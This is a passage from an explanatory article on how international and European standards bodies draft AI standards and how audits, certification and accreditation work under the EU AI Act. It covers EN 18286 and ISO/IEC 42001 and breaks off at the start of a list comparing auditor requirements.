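# Technical Standards Bodies in AI Auditing and Conformity Assessment

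## Who writes the standards, who audits and who checks the auditors

Technical standards bodies are organisations in which experts and national representatives agree on shared requirements, test methods and guidance, which they publish as standards. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Those for artificial intelligence (AI) cover matters such as how a developer measures error rates, what a system must record while it runs, and who inside a company is responsible for its risks.

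Auditors need standards because an audit systematically examines evidence against stated criteria. If two auditors apply different criteria to the same system, they answer different questions. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, also gives some standards a legal role. The Act places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring and scoring exams. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets those requirements. A provider that follows certain European standards is legally presumed to have met the requirements they cover.

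### The organisations that write standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in Geneva, is a private federation of national standards bodies, one per country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the US seat, according to its *ISO Management System Standards vs. Conformity Assessment Standards (Part 1)*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also private, has a similar structure and covers electrical and electronic technology. ISO and IEC share a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the international AI standards. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards.

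EU law recognises only three European standardisation organisations. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, are associations of national bodies from more than 30 countries, some of them outside the EU. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, admits companies and other organisations directly, for a fee. *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024), a paper from the technology industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE, describes all three as private organisations in partnership with public authorities. The European Commission supports some of their work with grants.

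CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards from SC 42 and other committees where they fit, and writes its own where European law or policy needs something different. Its work for the AI Act answers a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft the standards.

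An engineer, trade unionist or academic who wants to work on these standards usually applies through a national body. These bodies run "mirror committees", which follow the international work and help settle the country's position. Luxembourg's committee on AI has 28 delegates and follows both SC 42 and JTC 21. Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* warns small firms that some national committees charge for a seat. Some national bodies are private associations, such as Germany's DIN, while others, such as Luxembourg's, are part of the state.

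The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a private American professional association. Individuals and companies, rather than countries, take part in its standards work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, researches measurement and writes guidance, including the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023.

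### From proposal to published standard

The 21st edition of the ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* (2026), the first with a single procedure for both organisations, sets out how international standards are developed. A national body, an existing committee or another entitled party first submits a proposal justifying the new standard. The committee's participating members (P-members), which are national bodies that have committed to active work, then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Other national bodies may join as observers. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least four of them nominate experts, or five if the committee has more than 16 P-members. A no vote counts only if the national body gives a reason for it.

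The nominated experts write the text in a working group, where they act independently and not as delegates of their countries, according to ISO's guide to voting. Once they agree on a working draft, the committee normally circulates it to its national members for at least eight weeks of comment, and it must respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus, which the rulebook defines as general agreement marked by the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest. If someone keeps objecting, the committee's leaders must hear the objection and try in good faith to resolve it. They may then record it and proceed, and the objector may appeal. Journalists cannot attend the meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on the positions others took there.

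The draft next goes to every national body, inside or outside the committee, for a 12-week enquiry vote, during which ISO's members also collect comments in their own countries. It passes if at least two-thirds of the P-member votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 P-members and 10 other countries vote, for example, the draft needs at least 20 yes votes from the P-members and no more than 10 no votes in total. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the committee usually prepares a final draft for a six-week vote with the same thresholds, after which nobody may make technical changes.

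The ballots and the comment round take 38 weeks in total at their default lengths, not counting drafting. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

The first edition of a standard carries a "stability date" no more than five years after publication, and before then the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years, although the committee may begin a revision whenever it sees a need. A certification body or laboratory that finds a clause unclear may ask for a clarification. The responsible group should answer within four weeks of accepting the request, and its answer cannot change any requirement.

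Committees also publish lighter documents than full standards. A technical specification is for a subject still in development and skips the enquiry vote. A publicly available specification meets an urgent need, requires only a simple majority and lasts six years at most. A technical report contains information but no requirements, so an auditor cannot check a company against it. Lists of "AI standards" do not make this difference clear. Of the five JTC 21 publications that Portail Qualité lists as major, three are technical reports, including the one on conformity assessment.

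CEN and CENELEC follow a similar path. Experts prepare a draft, the national members put it out for public comment, and each country then votes. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, a unanimously approved standard goes to publication, while a draft that needs technical work is revised by the committee and submitted to a second ballot, the Formal Vote. Votes are weighted by population, according to CEN/TC 278's *How we work*, which describes the practice of CEN's committee on transport systems, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's, whereas in ISO each country has one vote. After a failed Formal Vote, the committee can revise the text and try again, publish it as a lesser type of document, drop it, or pass the work to ISO, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO provides for that last option and also allows CEN to adopt an ISO text whole.

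Countries can ignore an ISO standard, but every national member of CEN and CENELEC must issue every European standard as a national standard and withdraw any of its own that conflict. In 2020, for example, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 17000, which defines the vocabulary of conformity assessment, CEN adopted it unchanged, and Slovenia's national body, SIST (2020), reissued it as SIST EN ISO/IEC 17000. For the AI Act, the Commission also reviews standards against the law before it cites them in the EU's Official Journal.

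### Who assesses, and how

ISO/IEC 17000, as reprinted by SIST, classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. A company that checks its own product carries out a first-party assessment, or self-assessment. This is still the case if it hires an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, even if the consultant's report looks independent to a customer. A second-party assessment comes from somebody with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, a consumer organisation or a regulator that enforces consumer-protection law. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

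These assessors can test, inspect or audit. A tester follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic, for example by running a face-matching system on 10,000 pairs of photographs and counting the errors. An inspector examines the object and decides whether it conforms, relying on professional judgement where the requirement is general. For example, one might visit an airport that uses the face-matching system and decide whether its staff can override a false match in practice. An auditor gathers information about a product, process or organisation and evaluates how far it meets requirements fixed in advance.

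Certification is a statement that an independent body issues after reviewing the results of a test, inspection or audit. When the company itself makes such a statement, it is called a "declaration". Neither is a legal guarantee in itself.

A reader of a certificate also has to know what it covers. A product standard sets requirements for a thing, such as a maximum error rate or a log of certain events. A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, controls risks and corrects errors. ISO 9001, on quality management, was ISO's first standard of this type, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. The terms are easy to confuse, since an "AI system" is software and an "AI management system" is a set of policies and routines. A certificate for the routines is evidence that the company has, say, a procedure for finding bias and follows it, but it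 doesn't give an error rate for any product. A test report gives an error rate only for the version the laboratory ran, which the developer may replace a month later.

### The chain of trust

ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO does not certify anybody. A company that calls itself "ISO certified" has a certificate from a separate certification body, often a private firm that it pays to audit it against the criteria in the standard. An accreditation body assesses the certification body and formally recognises it as competent. Accreditation bodies supervise laboratories and inspection bodies in the same way.

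ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment, CASCO, writes the rules for each link in the 17000 series. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a set of slides from an accreditation body, matches each activity to its document. Five of these matter most for AI:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing and calibration laboratories, which must show that they are competent, impartial and able to produce valid results consistently, according to ISO's *Delivering supply chain confidence*. A laboratory that gives a pass-or-fail verdict also needs a decision rule that allows for uncertainty in its measurements.
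- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies. In the new edition ISO (2026) reduced the categories of independence from three to two.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the competence, consistency and impartiality that ISO (2015) expects of bodies that audit and certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is the counterpart for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and the edition that ISO (2012) issued is still current.
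- ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation bodies themselves. ISO (2017) requires competence, consistent operation and impartiality of them too.

With no higher authority above them, accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011 and agree to recognise each other's work based on those evaluations. In Europe they do this through European Accreditation, which had 47 members in June 2026, of whom 44 had signed its recognition agreement (European Accreditation, *EA Report to Global ACI and REGIONS June 2026*, 2026). At world level, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over from two older organisations on 1 January 2026 and now runs a single recognition arrangement. Its first members included 156 accreditation bodies, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. The aim is that a buyer in Japan can rely on a certificate from Spain without ordering a second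 audit.

### One CV-screening tool, link by link

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs can assess its own compliance without an outside assessor. Its engineers might run the software on several thousand old applications and compare the error rates for men and women. An internal auditor might review the technical documentation, in which the Act requires the provider to record how it built and tested the system. A manager then signs the EU declaration of conformity. Providers of some other high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones, may have to use a notified body, which is an assessor that an EU state has designated.

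A bank considering buying the software sends two employees to Lyon to read the test records and question the engineers. They carry out a second-party assessment and sign a report for the bank's purchasing department. ISO/IEC 17000 has no special name for this kind of statement, and other customers will probably never see the report.

The company wants evidence it can show to everyone. It pays an independent laboratory, accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, to run the software on a fixed set of CVs and sign a test report. It also hires a certification body, accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1, to audit its management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors examine policies, risk records and complaint handling, and the certification body signs a certificate in the company's name. The certificate does not cover the quality of the ranking software. For that, the company would need a product certificate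 from a body working under ISO/IEC 17065, and that body would need a scheme, which is a set of rules on which requirements apply and how to check them. SC 42 is still drafting ISO/IEC 42007, its guidance on building such schemes for AI.

France's national accreditation body, COFRAC, has assessed both the laboratory and the certification body. Its assessors read files, watch the auditors at work and sign accreditation certificates that list what each body is competent to do. Assessors from other European accreditation bodies evaluate COFRAC. Neither group of assessors examines the ranking software itself. If the software marks down applicants who took time off to raise children, the engineers, the bank's visitors and the laboratory had the best chance of noticing. The laboratory had that chance only if its test procedure covered career breaks.

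People who agree on how this system works still disagree about what to use it for. Supporters of the European approach want standards with legal weight, so that providers know in advance what will satisfy the law. Others prefer a single international management-system audit that a company can pass once and show in every market. Critics of both approaches argue that standards committees should not settle questions about people's rights. Some researchers doubt that there is much to standardise yet, because they consider the methods for testing AI too immature.

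## The case for European standards that carry legal weight

The European Commission and the European standards bodies defend a division of labour in which legislators decide how much protection people must have, experts write standards for how to provide it, and companies that follow those standards know in advance that they have done enough.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, leaving a gap that a standard has to fill. An error rate tolerable in software for ranking CVs might be dangerous in software for reading X-rays, and legislators would need years to correct a wrong number. But without a number, or at least a test method, providers have to guess what each country's authority will accept.

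The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985. Before then, its legislators tried to write technical specifications into laws, and could spend years on a single type of product. Under the "New Approach" of that year, a law contains only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical details, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. Such laws cover toys, lifts and medical devices. A European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law is legally called a "harmonised standard".

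Supporters also expect economic benefits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) argues that harmonised standards let companies compete on equal terms, help small firms in particular, and indirectly lower costs for consumers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* adds that they create legal certainty and turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". These benefits are still predictions, because no provider has yet had to prove that it meets the high-risk requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed those requirements to December 2027 at the earliest.

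### What the Commission asked for

A standard can gain this legal weight only if the Commission has requested it, and European standards bodies are free to refuse such requests. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. It replaced that request in June 2025 because the final law differed from the proposal and the two bodies had reported significant delays.

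Eight of the ten subjects in the request concern the AI system itself: risk management, the quality of datasets, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They correspond to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, except for Article 11, on technical documentation, which has no matching subject. The other two are conformity assessment (Article 43) and the provider's quality management system (Article 17), including how the provider monitors a product after sale.

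The European Commission also set conditions for the drafting. Where possible, each harmonised standard must include objectively verifiable criteria and test methods. The drafters may build on international ISO and IEC texts only if their definitions and aims are compatible with the Act. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 on this ground. Each harmonised standard must also state which legal requirements it covers and to what extent.

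The decision gave the two bodies ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, to deliver everything, and they missed the deadline. It also requires them to report progress every three months, although the European Commission told the Ombudsman that the interval was six months.

### How the Commission reviews a draft

The Commission calls writing standards a "private, independently operating activity". It checks that the standards bodies follow the procedure in EU law and that the text matches the Act, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content beyond that. It does try to catch problems early through its seven non-voting observers in JTC 21. Five of them come from the AI Office unit that oversees how the Act is applied.

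In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The problem with detail matters most for the supporters' argument, because a standard on accuracy that only restates the Act's phrase "appropriate level" gives providers no more guidance than the Act does.

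For many product laws, the Commission relies on outside consultants to assess standards. For AI, it has decided to use its own staff, with help from its Joint Research Centre, but they will apply the same criteria. These appear in ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*, which the standards bodies also use to check their own drafts before the public enquiry and again before the Formal Vote. A standard must be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests must be reproducible. It may not interpret the law, for example by suggesting that only some of the legal requirements are valid, and it must name any relevant risks it does not cover. A consultant who finds a critical fault reports a "lack of compliance" and states whether the committee needs to make a few changes or redraft the document.

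One criterion on the checklist fits AI badly. The reviewer must check that a standard sets requirements for the design and properties of a product, not for a company's "competence or resources". This rule makes sense in product safety, where the checklist originated, because a lift cable can be judged by whether it holds the load. But Article 17 requires the provider to have a management system, and a standard on management systems can hardly avoid covering staff and resources. The reviewer can mark the criterion as not applicable, so it need not block such a standard, but the Commission still has to judge a quality-management standard with a checklist designed for product safety.

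If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a step lawyers call "citation". It may also cite a standard with a restriction that excludes the part that falls short. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. People affected by an AI system and the groups that represent them can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they cannot lodge a formal objection themselves.

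### What the presumption is worth

Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for the system itself (Chapter III, Section 2, Articles 8 to 15) if it conforms to all or part of a cited harmonised standard, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Article 40 also provides for standards on general-purpose AI models, whose obligations are in another chapter.

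The phrase "to the extent" limits the benefit a good deal. Suppose a cited standard specifies how to measure a system's overall error rate but does not cover differences between groups of people. A company that follows it can rely on the presumption if an authority questions the overall rate. If the authority asks why the system makes twice as many mistakes with older applicants, the company has to defend itself with its own evidence.

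The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of argument, so an authority has to show what is wrong with a system and the provider does not have to justify its methods from scratch. But the presumption does not make the system lawful. Article 79 allows an authority to find that a system breaks the law because the harmonised standard itself has shortcomings. Article 82 allows it to order changes to a system that meets all the Act's requirements but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

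A provider may also ignore the standards and show in its own way that it meets the requirements. For most high-risk systems, that choice means extra work and less legal certainty. For biometric systems, it also determines who carries out the assessment.

### If no suitable standard arrives

Article 41 allows the Commission to write technical rules itself. These "common specifications" create the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

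The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a text that departs from the request or pays too little attention to fundamental rights. It can do so only when the Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable standard and none is likely to appear there within a reasonable time. Once the Commission does cite a harmonised standard, it must repeal the specifications that cover the same requirements.

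The legislators left Article 41 unchanged in 2026. In negotiations over other product laws, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has also insisted that common specifications be only a fallback. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, despite the missed deadline, it had no plans at that stage to develop common specifications for AI. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. Guidance can help a provider understand the law, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

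This reluctance makes sense if, as supporters believe, JTC 21 has expertise and industry backing that the Commission lacks. It also reduces the Commission's leverage, because a standards body that runs late has little reason to fear that someone else will do the work.

### Who needs an outside assessor

Article 43 determines how a provider shows that its system meets the requirements. The route depends mainly on what the system is for.

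| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
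| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body, or a public authority for some public-sector users |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the law on that product, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, seven of which are in the top row. Those seven are subject to internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (European Union, 2024), and this rule still stands. The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that professional certifiers had their experience in product safety and that these systems carry different kinds of risk. They described the limit on outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can later extend such assessment to the seven areas.

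Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks the technical documentation against each requirement in Section 2, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to see the documentation before the product goes on sale, though authorities can demand it afterwards.

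Annex VII is much more intrusive. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation of each system. It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where necessary. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for listed uses, and carries out periodic audits. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

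Manufacturers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the existing product law. The maker of AI software that reads X-rays, for example, goes through the assessment for medical devices, which then also covers the requirements of Section 2. In 2024 the legislators added only some of Annex VII to these assessments, mainly the parts on access to data, further tests and access to models. In 2026 the European Union added an assessment of the quality management system and later surveillance of it. Notified bodies that already work under a product law can also assess the AI requirements if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a system is part of a regulated product and also listed in Annex III, the product procedure applies.

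Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Section 2. A toymaker with full standards for its toy but none for the AI inside would therefore need an outside assessor. Harmonised standards matter to these manufacturers in the same way as they do to biometric companies.

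### The CV-screening tool and a biometric system

The company that sells CV-ranking software can assess itself with or without a harmonised standard, since recruitment is one of the seven areas, but a standard can shift the burden of proof if somebody later complains. Suppose a rejected applicant reports that the software marks down people with career breaks, and a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale, investigates. If the company tested for bias under a cited standard that covers the point, the authority has to presume the method was good enough unless it can show otherwise. A company that designed its own test has to persuade the authority that the test was adequate, even if it was just as good as the one in the standard.

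Suppose a company sells software that compares faces in a stadium crowd with photographs of banned supporters, in a country where the law allows this. The software is a remote biometric identification system, which is in the first of the eight areas. The company may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that the system meets Section 2. If none exist, or if it applies only part of a standard, it must use a notified body.

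If the company follows the harmonised standards on data, oversight and cybersecurity but tests robustness by its own method, it needs a notified body, even if its method is better. If it follows all the standards but the Commission has restricted one clause on accuracy, it needs a notified body only for the restricted part. If it follows them all and there are no restrictions, it can choose to assess itself. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body under Annex VII, so the company cannot pick its own. But Annex VII applies to the police version on the same conditions as to the stadium version, so a company that has applied the standards in full can avoid outside assessment there too.

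Supporters see this as a fair exchange. Detailed, reproducible tests leave less for an assessor to decide, and a company that does not follow the standards must still have an outside assessor check its reasoning. The argument depends on how demanding the standards are. If their tests are vague, a biometric company can avoid outside assessment by following a text that a notified body would have found too weak. The standards cannot easily fix this by requiring an independent test, because reviewers following the checklist look for clauses that impose first-, second- or third-party testing and treat them as a fault.

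### EN 18286, the first standard to get through

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The national members' Formal Vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, presumably counting from the vote.

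The public-enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows how the standard works, although the final version numbers its clauses differently. The provider first identifies the laws that apply to it, decides which of its AI systems the quality management system will cover, and writes a compliance strategy. Top management then sets a quality policy and assigns responsibilities. Further clauses deal with measurable objectives, resources, staff competence and communication.

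The longest part of the standard covers the life cycle of an AI system. Before release, the provider has to address risks, define the stages of the life cycle, control design and development, verify and validate the system, manage data and prepare the product documentation. Another clause covers environmental sustainability. The requirements for the period after release cover monitoring, suppliers, changes to the system, serious incidents and the correction of faults. The last clauses require the provider to review and improve its arrangements. A company that already has a quality management system, such as a medical-device maker that follows ISO 13485, can add the new requirements to it instead of running a second one.

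Much of this resembles ISO 9001, and an annex compares the two clause by clause. But while "quality" in ISO 9001 includes what customers expect, the draft of EN 18286 defines it as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer might be happy with a CV tool that quietly filters out older applicants. That satisfaction would count in the tool's favour under ISO 9001 but not under EN 18286.

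The draft is weaker on how a provider should check its system's effect on people's rights. It suggests consulting the people concerned or organisations that represent them, testing in real conditions, asking independent experts and talking to the bodies that enforce those rights. But these suggestions appear in a note on what verification "can include", and the annex on consultation is informative, which in a standard means guidance. An auditor therefore could not fail a company merely for consulting nobody.

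### What Annex ZA covers

Every harmonised standard has an annex that links its clauses to provisions of the law, and this annex limits the scope of the presumption of conformity. In EN 18286, Annex ZA lists only Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1).

Article 17(1) lists thirteen things a quality management system must contain, including a compliance strategy, test procedures, data management, a risk management system, incident reporting and a framework of responsibilities. The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex ZA leaves out the next part of Article 11(1), which sets out what the documentation must contain.

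Annex ZA also leaves out Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, which contain nearly all the requirements for the AI system itself. EN 18286 has clauses on risk and data, but like any management-system standard it covers only the company's procedures for them. The CV company might show an auditor that it always follows a well-written procedure for checking training data and still have data that under-represent women returning to work. Authorities would have no reason to presume that the data comply with Article 10. Similarly, a procedure for reporting serious incidents helps with Article 17, but the duty to report them on time is in Article 73, which Annex ZA also leaves out.

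Some publicity has overstated the standard's legal effect. On 23 July 2026, the British standards body BSI announced in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard helps companies manage risk "whilst providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission did not cite the standard until 14 October, so it gave no presumption for almost twelve weeks, and since then the presumption has covered only the two provisions in Annex ZA. Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, several of whom work at the Commission's research centre, do say that the standard must be published in the Official Journal, a condition BSI left out.

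The catalogue text from iTeh Standards gets the timing right but promises the benefit to "products manufactured in conformity with" the standard, and products can't be manufactured to a management-system standard. The Longterm Wiki website describes companies that apply harmonised standards as "presumed compliant with AI Act requirements", but omits the limit in Article 40. Even the European Commission told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant with the corresponding EU legislation". That is roughly true of a standard that covers a whole law, but EN 18286 covers a small part of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC also declares that the standard "changes everything", but it is more accurate when it promises a clearer route to showing conformity, "especially" with Article 17.

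### Does the presumption reach Article 17 at all?

Even the claim about Article 17 is open to doubt. Article 40(1) creates a presumption for the requirements in Section 2, but Article 17 is in Section 3, which contains the obligations of providers and deployers. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a company that follows the some forty pages of requirements in EN 18286 a presumption only for the first sentence of Article 11(1). That sentence is in Section 2 and requires the company to write its documentation on time.

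Several texts support the literal reading. The recitals of the European Commission's 2025 request link the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 and mention Article 17 separately. The draft of EN 18286 defines the Act's "essential requirements" as those in Section 2, although the title of Annex ZA describes it as showing which essential requirements the standard covers. And when the legislators wanted the presumption to extend beyond Section 2, to the obligations for general-purpose models, they wrote that into Article 40(1).

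The EU institutions, however, have acted as if a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission asked for a harmonised standard on quality management and examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give that presumption, which would have been pointless if no standard could. It then cited EN 18286, whose Annex ZA names Article 17(1). In 2026 the European Union added a passage to Article 40(2) that tells the Commission to request further standards for companies that fall under both the AI Act and a product law. These standards are meant to make it easier to comply with both laws at once and to gain a presumption of conformity, and the passage names both Section 2 and Section 3. The legislators evidently believed that a standard could create a presumption for Section 3, but they did not change Article 40(1), the sentence that creates the presumption.

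The most likely explanation is a drafting mistake in 2024 that nobody corrected in 2026. A court could well read the two paragraphs together and extend the presumption to Article 17, but a provider cannot be sure it would. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this for all member states.

For the CV company the difference is probably small. On either reading of Article 40(1), an authority that questions its quality management would find it hard to dismiss a system built on the standard that the Commission requested, reviewed and cited for this purpose. The choice of reading makes no practical difference to the stadium company, which can avoid a notified body only by applying standards that cover Section 2. EN 18286 covers one sentence of that section. The company will have to use a notified body until the Commission cites the standards on data, accuracy, oversight and the other Section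 2 requirements, and JTC 21 has yet to finish most of them.

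## The case for one international management-system audit

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, came out in December 2023. A company in any country can hire a certification body to audit it against the standard. ISO, IEC, certification bodies and many multinational firms see this audit as the natural basis for AI assessment. They argue that AI products change too fast for fixed tests, so an independent auditor should examine how a company controls its AI. They want each company to go through this audit only once, using a method that every country recognises.

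A test report covers only one version of a product, but some systems keep learning after release. The standard's introduction says that a company using such a system needs arrangements to keep its use of AI responsible as the system's behaviour changes (ISO, 2023). Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* recommends managing AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

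A single audit can also cost less. A company with six AI products in ten countries could face sixty assessments if every country required its own for each product, whereas one audit can cover the organisation behind all six. IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, whose work passed to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated in 2026, described its main task as developing "a single worldwide program of conformity assessment". DQS, a German certification body with American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, tells customers that certificates under that accreditation are recognised internationally. But BSI (2026) has three accreditations for the same service, from the UK, the Netherlands and the United States. One would be enough if recognition worked as smoothly as promised, so customers or authorities presumably still care who accredited the certifier.

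KPMG Canada (2026) said it became certified because boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI and whether a company can demonstrate its controls. It added that the process gave it experience to share with clients. KPMG sells such advice and certification bodies sell the audits, so neither is a neutral judge of the need for them. Their case for accreditation is stronger. As companies rushed to advertise AI audits, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers.

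### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is 51 pages long (IEC, 2023) and applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. Its requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, follow the same template as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, so a company that already runs a management system under either standard can extend it to cover AI.

Under clause 4, the company works out what its AI systems are for, what role it plays (developer, supplier, customer or several of these), which laws apply and who has a stake in the results. It then sets the scope of the management system. This choice matters because the standard allows the "organisation" to be one part of a larger body. A bank could put its fraud-detection department through the audit and leave out the department that decides on loans.

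Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning duties. Clause 6 covers planning and contains the core of the standard. The company must assess its AI risks and decide how to treat them. It must separately assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on this assessment. It must also set objectives, but it chooses the target figures itself. The CV company, for example, might decide to bring the difference in error rates between men and women below two percentage points by June.

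Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence, communication and record-keeping. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans and repeat the risk and impact assessments. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, conduct internal audits and report to top management, which reviews the whole system.

Clause 10 covers how an organization responds to a "nonconformity", which is a failure to fulfil a requirement. A "corrective action" removes the cause of the failure so that it does not happen again. If an engineer forgot to test a model, for example, running the test corrects the mistake, but the corrective action is to change the release process so that nobody can forget the test.

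### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists the controls from which a company chooses its responses to risk. There are 38, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. A control can be any measure that changes a risk or keeps it at the same level, such as a policy, procedure or device. The controls cover subjects including the resources behind an AI system, the responsible use of data and dealings with third parties, according to ITWeb's *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026). Annex B explains how to put each control into practice.

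A company does not have to adopt every control, and it may add its own. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", which lists all the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The CV company might include controls on training data and exclude those on outside suppliers because it builds its own models. If an auditor found that the software sends CVs to another firm's language model for summarising, the company could not defend excluding the supplier controls.

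The statement of applicability is therefore the most informative document for anyone who wants to know what an audit covered, but it does not show that the controls work. ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls do not always have their intended or assumed effect.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already governs bodies that certify management systems of every kind, from food safety to energy use. But an auditor who can check a bakery's hygiene records may not know how a machine-learning model can go wrong. ISO (2025) says ISO/IEC 42006 was needed because auditing AI takes specialised knowledge, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) adds that AI management systems were a new certification market. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. By then, several well-known AI companies had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates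 from auditors who did not yet have to meet the new standard's requirements.

India's accreditation board for certification bodies sets the old and new rules side by side in a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The main differences are these:

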